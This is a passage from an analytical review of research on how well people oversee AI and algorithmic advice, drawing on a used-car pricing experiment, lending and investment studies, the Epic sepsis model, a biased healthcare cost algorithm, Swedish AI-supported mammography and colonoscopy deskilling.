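If a course can't teach people to spot an AI's errors, perhaps explanations from the AI can make those errors easier to see. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or assessing used cars but did not work in the car trade. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 car advertisements were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave its verdict on each advertisement, and the researchers chose the advertisements so that it was right on exactly 75% of them.

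One group saw only the overall verdict. A second group also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
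| Three verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Three verdicts, each explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People who used the richest screen made better decisions overall, as the last column shows, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors than those who saw only the verdict. Their decisions improved because they agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. In signal detection terms, they required more evidence before overriding the AI, while their ability to tell right advice from wrong stayed much the same. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the car would have scored 75%, better than any of the four groups.

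Adding separate verdicts made people follow correct advice more often and reject wrong advice less often. Both changes were statistically significant, though the small gain in overall accuracy was not. Adding explanations also made people follow correct advice more often, but did not significantly change how often they rejected wrong advice.

In 1,000 decisions, the richest screen would prevent about 72 wrongful overrides of correct advice but lead people to accept about 20 more AI errors. It is therefore worth using unless an accepted error does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a wrongful override. That could be the case for a bank deciding whether to approve loans, where one bad loan can cost as much as losing many customers.

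When the separate verdicts on an advertisement agreed, showing them cut the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference (46.2% and 46.7%). Participants seem to have treated agreement as independent confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

The participants' behaviour was understandable, however. The researchers deliberately made the AI equally accurate whether or not its verdicts agreed, and did not tell participants when they got a price wrong. In many real systems, errors are more likely when sources conflict, so agreement is some reassurance. A bank whose AI reads both a borrower's accounts and a written business plan would have to check its own records to find out whether the AI is more accurate when the two agree.

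Expertise in the task may not help people use explanations well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether examples of praise for a pupil were effective, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Written explanations increased over-reliance, but highlighting the relevant words did not. Neither significantly improved accuracy, and both took more time. Tutors spent about ten seconds on each example with a written explanation, compared with six when they saw only the AI's label.

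The tutors accepted fewer of the AI's errors than the public did, but they also rejected more of its correct suggestions and ended up slightly less accurate. They were no better than the public without the AI, so it is doubtful whether they were experts at this task. Of the questions the AI got wrong, both groups also got just over half wrong without its help. Researchers who count every wrong answer that matches the AI's as over-reliance will therefore blame the AI for many mistakes that people would have made anyway.

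Some good evidence in favour of explanations comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians worked on radiology cases with LLM advice in different formats. A plain answer improved accuracy by 5 points, which could be chance, and a list of possible diagnoses improved it even less. Advice that explained the reasoning behind the diagnosis helped physicians find and correct the LLM's errors.

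The difference may be that a doctor can check a medical explanation. If an LLM bases a diagnosis on fluid around the lung, a radiologist can look at the image and see whether the fluid is there. Mishra and colleagues suspect this was the problem with their explanations, which described how the AI had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. People who read about the AI's reasoning may even spend less time looking at the case.

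Other research fits this account. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises work in which explanations made people trust right and wrong answers alike, whereas links to sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the exact wording. In some experiments, requiring people to decide before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance but required more effort. It did not protect against over-reliance in the heart-sound study.

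For the bank whose AI drafts credit proposals, this suggests showing the page of the accounts that each figure came from, rather than adding a paragraph justifying the figure. An approver can check a number against the page in a few seconds, but a fluent justification of a misread number may only make it more convincing.

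## Experiments on human review in lending and investment advice

A loan officer who doubts an AI's credit score can't check it on the spot, the way a radiologist can check an AI's mark against the scan, because nobody knows whether the score was right until the borrower repays or defaults. Researchers who study lending therefore follow real loans for months or years, or ask bankers to assess past loans whose outcomes are already on record.

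The results of the lending experiments seem to conflict. In one large experiment, an algorithm made more profitable car loans than professional underwriters did. In another, borrowers made fewer late payments when lenders had more freedom to adjust an algorithm's advice. The experiments differ in how employers paid the lending staff, what the staff knew about the borrowers and what the researchers compared.

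### Bankers warned about a discriminatory AI

A lending decision can also be wrong because it is unfair, whether or not the loan is repaid. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent unfair decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (HR).

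The "borrowers" were members of the public who had earlier played a trust game. Each received a loan of play money worth about €4.30, which tripled in value, and could return any amount. Each banker then saw 12 pairs of borrowers and chose one from each pair to lend to. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen borrowers had returned. The HR professionals did the same with job applicants, whose performance was measured by the number of sums they could do in five minutes.

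A third of the participants chose alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI and a third from a "generic" AI. Both AIs used the applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The generic AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

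Participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. The warning may still have had some effect, since no group used the generic AI without it.

Participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

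Even this weak influence changed whom participants chose. Without an AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

The participants' own preferences help to explain why. Before participants made their choices, the researchers asked them which kinds of applicant they favoured and how much each characteristic mattered to them. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences influenced their choices about equally strongly whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The AI's advice therefore shifted the average decision but did not remove the reviewers' own biases.

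An Italian banker who prefers Italians will sometimes reject a fair AI's recommendation of a German. This override makes the outcome less fair, even though it looks like independent judgement. If the AI unfairly favours Germans, the banker's preference will sometimes correct it. A bank therefore can't tell from the number of overrides whether they make outcomes more or less fair.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the reviewers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement supports this, but a dislike of algorithms may not be the only reason reviewers disagreed with the AI. Thirteen participants took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They said they could judge individual cases better than an AI, complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's were right, and asked for more guidance on when to override it. When their employer's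 interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first.

Lending a few euros to a stranger in a game is very different from approving a mortgage. The bankers' pay also gave them little reason to go against the generic AI, which was more accurate than the fair one on the data used to build them (92% against 85%). But the choice of AI, which the organisation makes, affected the balance between men and women more than the reviewers' awareness of its bias did. The Joint Research Centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends training, clear rules for overrides, and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases.

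### Underwriters against an equation

For several years, a US car-loan company randomly assigned applications either to its human underwriters or to an algorithm that made the whole decision. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares the roughly 140,000 resulting loans. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

Both figures are relative, and the absolute differences are smaller. About 23% of all borrowers defaulted, and Jansen and colleagues show in their online appendix that the algorithm reduced the default rate by about 1.6 percentage points. It earned roughly 2.5 cents more on each dollar invested. Many of the loans were still running, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit, but the gain was similar among loans that had already ended.

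Some of the extra profit came from higher interest rates. The algorithm charged an average of about 0.44 percentage points more than the underwriters did, on loans that typically cost around 19% a year. Borrowers who would have repaid at either rate were worse off.

The algorithm was a regression equation, simple by current standards, that multiplies risk factors such as income and credit score by fixed weights and adds them up to estimate the chance of default. The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. Two borrowers at opposite ends of a tier would get the same rate from an underwriter, but the equation could produce a different risk estimate for each.

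On simple, low-risk loans, the underwriters did about as well as the algorithm. They fell behind on the risky and complex ones, where many people would expect human judgement to be most useful. The researchers measured complexity by how badly statistical models had forecast similar loans, so the complex loans are the kind a bank might send to a person because its model's prediction is uncertain. These underwriters were worse at such cases than at the rest, whereas the earlier example of selective review assumed that officers would be equally good at both.

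The underwriters' pay was probably part of the problem. They earned a monthly commission and had to outbid other lenders for each loan. An underwriter who could fit a risky borrower just inside a cheaper tier could offer a lower rate and win the loan, while the company carried the risk. Economists call this an agency conflict, because the employee's interests differ from the employer's. The algorithm's advantage was larger at thresholds where such conflicts were likely. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, summarised this as people doing worse where they had the most to gain from strategic manipulation. The company might have closed some of the gap by keeping its underwriters and changing its commission scheme.

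The experiment is strong evidence about who should make this kind of decision, but only indirect evidence about oversight, because no underwriter reviewed the algorithm's work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tend to worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them, which suggests that routine review would have reduced the profit. The underwriters might still have caught a few of the algorithm's worst mistakes.

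### Where lenders' judgement helped

Many suppliers lend to their customers by letting them pay after delivery. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 such suppliers, with close to 500,000 customers between them. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service that uses a neural network to predict whether a business will pay on time and recommends a credit limit for it.

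In November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to reflect expertise and private information that the model lacked. The other half saw only the recommended limit. None of the suppliers knew they were in an experiment.

Over the next two months, payment defaults fell by 13% more among the suppliers with the slider than among those without it. "Default" has a much milder meaning here than in the car-loan experiment, since it includes any customer who was up to 30 days late. Fewer debts also went to collection agencies. The suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They appear to have made many small cuts to some customers' credit and fewer, larger increases for others.

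Almost all of the improvement came from customers that were private firms without social media accounts. For listed companies and private firms that used social media, the suppliers without the slider did just as well. This is probably because the model had little data on the most obscure firms, while the supplier's staff had dealt with them in person. Staff were also more likely to have written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most, and some of these comments recorded a customer's promise to pay.

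Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment records than those without it. They may have taken the risk on purpose to win business, since their total orders grew by 68% more than the other group's. But the researchers had only each supplier's total orders, so they could not check whether the extra orders came from the riskier customers.

The slider experiment compared more human discretion with less, not people with a model working alone. Suppliers in both groups had already been departing from the recommended limits, by 62% on average, and the slider increased the size of these departures by 18% relative to the other group. The researchers had not registered their customer groups in advance, although they used an automated search for differences to guard against picking convenient groups. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

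Loan records from a small-business lender support the same conclusion. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that loan officers added more profit to an AI's recommendations when they collected and used more "soft" information, meaning impressions and local knowledge that don't fit easily into a database.

#### Spotting a recommendation that contradicts itself

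A loan officer with no private knowledge of a borrower may still notice when an AI's reasons make no sense. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025, *The Power of Disagreement*) tested this in a field experiment on real loan evaluations by varying whether evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation.

Lu explained in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but chose their overrides better. They tended to step in when the factors seemed inconsistent with each other or with the case. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while listing mostly favourable factors. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, and the evaluators prevented wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of bad loans.

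The researchers changed the information on the screen. The algorithm was highly accurate, most of the benefit came from a small number of corrections, and Lu says that excessive disagreement made decisions worse. It is therefore risky to summarise the result as evidence for encouraging officers to question AI, as the university's article does.

In signal detection terms, these evaluators became better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. Participants who judged used-car prices in Mishra and colleagues' experiment did not improve in this way, although they also saw explanations. Professional experience may account for the difference, or the loan algorithm's reasons may have been easier to check against the application. The interview gives the direction of the effects but not their size or the number of evaluators, so it is hard to say how much a bank would gain.

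In *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a related lending experiment that Lu describes on his research page, people achieved a lower default rate than the machine alone when they had both extensive information about borrowers and the machine's explanations. Having both seems to have prompted them to reconsider details they had overlooked.

### Investment advice with a banker's approval

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a German savings bank to study what happens when a banker has the final say over an AI's advice. The bank was considering a new investment in which customers would lend money to individuals.

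Researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict defaults, and it was 73% accurate. Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each, drawn from a set of 24 whose outcomes the researchers knew. For each loan, a banker recommended whether to invest, saw the AI's estimate of the risk and then made a final recommendation. The bankers earned €10 for each correct recommendation out of two picked at random.

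The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues say that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. That claim is too strong for a study of only 27 bankers, because the reported figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of about 2.

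Despite the small average difference, the bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's only 70% of the time. With only two possible answers, each mismatch either corrected an AI error or introduced a new one. If both figures cover the same loans, the bankers corrected 13 or 14 errors in every 100 recommendations and introduced 16 or 17. That is close to break-even, and the bank would also have paid for the bankers' time.

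#### How customers responded

In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches each considered ten loans, with €100 to invest in each. They decided once on their own and again after receiving advice. Some received the AI's advice, and others received the advice that bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's estimate. The researchers told part of the second group that the advice came from a banker working with an AI, and told the rest only that it came from a banker.

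Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, 79% of decisions matched it when customers knew a banker was involved, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone. Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who also heard about the AI, so customers do not seem to have expected the two together to be more accurate. A follow-up experiment with 100 people recruited online suggested that the difference came from emotional trust in the banker.

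Following the advice raised customers' final payoffs because seven of the ten recommendations were right. The researchers calculated the increase as 45% on a logarithmic scale, where avoiding one heavy loss can outweigh several ordinary gains, so the figure doesn't mean that customers took home 45% more money.

The banker's involvement made the advice more persuasive without making it measurably more accurate. This helps customers who would otherwise ignore good advice, but, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, their trust in the banker would also lead them to follow bad advice. A bank that advertises human oversight may therefore reduce its customers' own checking and leave the banker as the only person likely to catch an error.

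### Why the results differ

The five main experiments answer different questions, and only some of them compare a reviewed AI with the AI alone.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | What people knew that the model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | People with a fair AI, a discriminatory AI or no AI | Nothing about the applicants |
| Jansen and colleagues | People alone and an algorithm alone | Sometimes, extra details from the car dealer |
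| Costello and colleagues | More and less freedom to adjust a model's advice | Their own dealings with the customer |
| Wang and colleagues | People with and without the algorithm's reasons | Whether those reasons seemed to fit the case |
| Yang and colleagues | Bankers with an AI and the AI alone | Nothing about the borrowers |

The savings bank's advisers had the same seven facts about each loan as the AI. They could only weigh those facts differently, and it is hard to do that better than a model trained on a million loans. The suppliers, by contrast, knew things about their customers that the model's data lacked, and their judgement helped most where the model probably had the least information. Extra information can raise a reviewer's detection rate without raising the false override rate, but only if it is reliable. A car dealer's assurance about a buyer may not be, because the dealer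 wants to sell the car.

It would make more sense for a bank's staff to review the cases where they have information the model lacks, such as a loan to a business whose owner they have met, than every application on which the model is unsure. The car-loan underwriters did worst on complex loans. The two groups of cases will overlap, since a model is often unsure because it has little data, but a loan can also be hard for anyone to predict.

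Good information is less useful if staff gain by ignoring it. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers contributed less where agency problems were greater, which fits the car lender's experience with commission. Paying for accuracy is not enough, since the savings bank's advisers earned money only for correct recommendations and still did no better than the AI.

None of these findings shows how well people oversee LLMs. The car lender used a regression equation, Credit2B and the savings bank used neural networks that produced scores, and the Joint Research Centre used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Such models predict one outcome from a fixed list of facts. The regional bank's tool for drafting credit proposals can make different mistakes, such as misreading a figure, which an approver can check before lending the money.

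## Evidence from AI systems in daily use

In most of the experiments, reviewers had some chance of catching the AI's mistakes. Hospitals have also used systems whose worst errors nobody could have spotted from a single case. Researchers found two well-known examples, in 2019 and 2021, only by comparing a system's scores with the health of thousands of patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

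In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

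The model raised an alert for 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 who developed sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and doctors had already begun treating many of them. The model therefore found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 patients it flagged.

The main fault was what Epic had trained the model to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a high score could partly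 reflect a doctor's own suspicion. A test that uses this definition counts such an alert as a success, although the doctor learns nothing from it.

A nurse who answered an alert could examine the patient and find no sepsis, but false alarms are normal for any sepsis warning, so the nurse could learn little about the model from one. For the 1,709 patients the model missed, the nurse had no alert to question. More AI training would not have helped the nurse much with either problem.

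The hospital could have found the fault by running the model for a few months with the scores recorded but hidden from staff. It could then have compared the scores with the cases that met a clinical definition of sepsis, ignoring any score computed after a doctor had started to act. The Michigan researchers did much the same with past records.

Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition of sepsis, but argued that this definition was of little use to hospitals or patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* supports the criticism. It later tested the model in two county emergency departments and found that random alerts would have matched it on two standard measures of accuracy.

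#### What the second version achieved

In 2022 Epic released a different kind of sepsis model. It was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a large Boston-area hospital group.

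| Study | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2021) | Original | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Second, tuned locally | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13% to 26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, untuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

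The 2021 study defined sepsis differently, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. But the 2026 study of four health systems also ran the original model on the same patients, and the second version did better at every site.

A hospital still can't rely on another hospital's results. One of the four health systems needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and another needed 37. A hospital that copied the higher figure without testing it could miss many more patients than it expected. The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, which affected 30% of the sepsis patients at Michigan.

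The rate of false alerts also depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues found about 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once. When they assessed the scores hour by hour, which is closer to what staff experience, they found 24, and the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Part of the reason is that patients without sepsis usually leave within hours, so they have little time to set off a false alert.

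Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the load on staff. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, however, muting the model for eight hours after each alert cut the AUC to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An early false alarm can silence a later, correct alert. Tuttle and colleagues had not tuned their model and their paper is a preprint, so this result may not carry over to other hospitals, but it is still a good reason for a hospital to test its muting rule together with the model.

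The sepsis alerts may still partly reflect what doctors already suspect. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the doctor's first order for lactate, a blood test used when sepsis is suspected, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop in a similar check in 2026. Neither study tested whether the alerts saved lives.

Mass General Brigham ran its test before considering whether to use the model with patients, which is how local validation should work. Other organisations have been slower. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model, compared with 95 on the second version. Michigan used the original for its alerts until it switched in late 2024. It may have preferred weak alerts to none, or found ways to work around the faults. But its continued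 use of the model counts against the claim that organisations which know their AI's limits build better controls, because few can have known this model's limits better than Michigan.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many US health systems offer extra care, such as closer follow-up, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients most likely to benefit. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such algorithm at an academic medical centre. According to slides that SCAN Health Plan, a US insurer, published on the study, the software reaches 70 million patients a year.

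The algorithm predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, and the health system treated high predicted costs as a sign of high need. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

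The algorithm predicted costs accurately, as its developers intended, so a hospital that compared predicted with actual costs for its own patients would have found no problem. A doctor looking at a Black patient's moderate score would have seen no obvious mistake, and the patient would probably have gone on to have moderate costs. The unfairness showed only when researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score.

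A hospital could have made that comparison itself, because it held both the scores and the medical records. It would have taken all patients with similar scores and compared their average number of active chronic conditions by race. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* suggests a simpler first step, which is to ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Statistical tests can help answer that question. One, described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, showed a clear difference between high-risk Black and white patients when the target was total cost, but no significant difference when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

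*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* attributes the failure to possible gaps in AI literacy among data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians. This is plausible, but some of these groups could have done more about it than others. A clinician who knew that low scores might reflect poor access to care could have referred more Black patients by hand, but would not have known how far to correct each score. A data team could have used the same knowledge to change the algorithm's target for all patients. Obermeyer and colleagues later built a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate.

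These findings come from a single algorithm at one centre, so the bias may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But any health system that uses spending as a proxy for illness risks the same bias if some of its patients find it harder to get care.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together in routine care comes from Swedish breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Most images show no cancer, and radiologists are in short supply.

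The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, where the trial's leaders work.

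*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Lancet* in January 2026, reported the trial's final results on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. Counting them is the closest such a trial can get to counting missed cancers, although some will have started growing after the scan.

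| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Chance is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found, but it could explain the difference in interval cancers, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI support. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large (38 compared with 48).

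As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnoses, and treating those leaves women worse off. The small drop in interval cancers is mildly reassuring, because overdiagnosis alone would not have reduced them.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced radiologists, because MASAI measured the net result over all scans, and the AI probably scored most of them sensibly. Some radiologists in the trial may well have accepted a falsely low score and missed a cancer. If so, the AI's benefits on other scans outweighed those misses. The published results do not show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors, so although MASAI is strong evidence for this way of dividing the work, it is weak evidence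 about how well radiologists supervise AI.

A radiologist reads every scan, and the AI decides which scans get a second reading. The risk is that the AI scores a scan with cancer 9 or lower, so that only one radiologist reads it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening records, gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. The older of two versions, apparently the one used in MASAI, gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening. At that rate, about one such cancer in eight would have depended on a single radiologist. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the newer one was no better at flagging cancers that radiologists had missed.

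Other programmes have had radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan this way. A scan with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI cannot influence the first two readings, but both are still needed, so a programme short of radiologists would probably choose the MASAI model.

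### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Doctors who use AI every day might get worse at working without it, even if it improves their results while it is switched on. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this effect because hospitals already track how often doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI systems analyse the camera image and mark possible growths during the examination. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with AI, compared with 40.4% without it. In another, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it.

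Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it at the end of 2021. They compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after, when the date of the examination determined whether doctors used AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

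If regular use of AI caused this, it matters for oversight even when the system is working, because a doctor who searches less carefully is less likely to notice a growth that the AI has failed to mark.

The study cannot establish the cause, however, because it compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI. Any other change between the two periods could explain part of the drop. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies after they introduced the AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Assigning the AI by date makes it less likely that doctors kept it for their harder patients, but it does not account for changes that affected everyone.

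Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on the days without AI because they had grown used to its help. That would be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill, but the study could not distinguish between the two.

A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare both groups without it. Sánchez, who last searched the literature in August 2026, still based the case for lost skill on the Polish study alone and classed it as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. In October 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported that some hospitals were already introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. This seems reasonable for safeguards that have little downside, such as regular sessions without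 AI. Switching the AI off for long periods would be harder to justify, since the trials suggest that doctors would then miss adenomas they could have found.

### Loan officers with the final say

Lenders' records can show whether people improve an AI's decisions over a whole year of ordinary work, which the lending experiments mostly could not. At the Chinese small-business lender studied by Chen and colleagues, loan officers made all the decisions until 2020, and an AI then made them alone until mid-2023. The company brought people back after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge enough to cover the riskiest borrowers, and after competition pushed it towards businesses that its data described less well.

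The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns each application to a loan officer. The officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms. The researchers estimate that it would have earned 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms, so the officers added about 9%. However, the officers made about 43% of the loans less profitable, which a bank would miss if it looked only at the average.

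The officers offered more credit than the AI had recommended (about 162,000 yuan on average, compared with 127,000), at lower interest rates and over longer terms. Much of their extra profit therefore came from lending more money. A lender with limited funds might prefer the AI's smaller loans at higher interest rates. The profit figures also leave out the officers' pay.

The comparison depends on hypothetical profits. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the AI's terms and would have drawn on their credit in proportion to the AI's limit. Some borrowers might have gone to a competitor rather than pay the AI's higher rate, which would favour the officers. Smaller loans might also have been easier to repay, which would favour the AI. The researchers varied several of their assumptions and reached the same conclusions.

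#### What made officers better or worse

Loans were more profitable when officers' notes included certain soft information, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayments or why the business had been sued. Profit as a share of the amount lent was roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points higher on these loans.

Officers did worse, however, with borrowers from their own home town and when they had fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved. These and similar conflicts of interest lowered performance by 0.6 to 1 percentage point. Officers also did worse at the busiest hours and on working days around national holidays, which the researchers treat as signs of mental fatigue. Fatigue and algorithm aversion lowered performance by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

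The evidence on algorithm aversion is the weakest. Chen and colleagues inferred aversion when the borrower already had loans elsewhere or the officer asked for facts that the AI had already processed. An officer who asks for a bank statement again may distrust the model, or may have noticed something odd in the statement. One officer did tell the researchers that personal experience gave better judgement than the model, so some aversion probably existed.

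In July 2024 the company began to include the quality of approved loans, such as their default rate, in its assessment of officers. The officers' private information then became more valuable and conflicts of interest did less harm, but fatigue and algorithm aversion did more. Chen and colleagues think the policy may have caused this increase in harm. Officers who answer for bad loans may be more inclined to trust themselves over the model, and they have more to worry about when they are tired. The comparison is again between two periods, so other changes during 2024 could have contributed.

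#### Random checks at LendingClub

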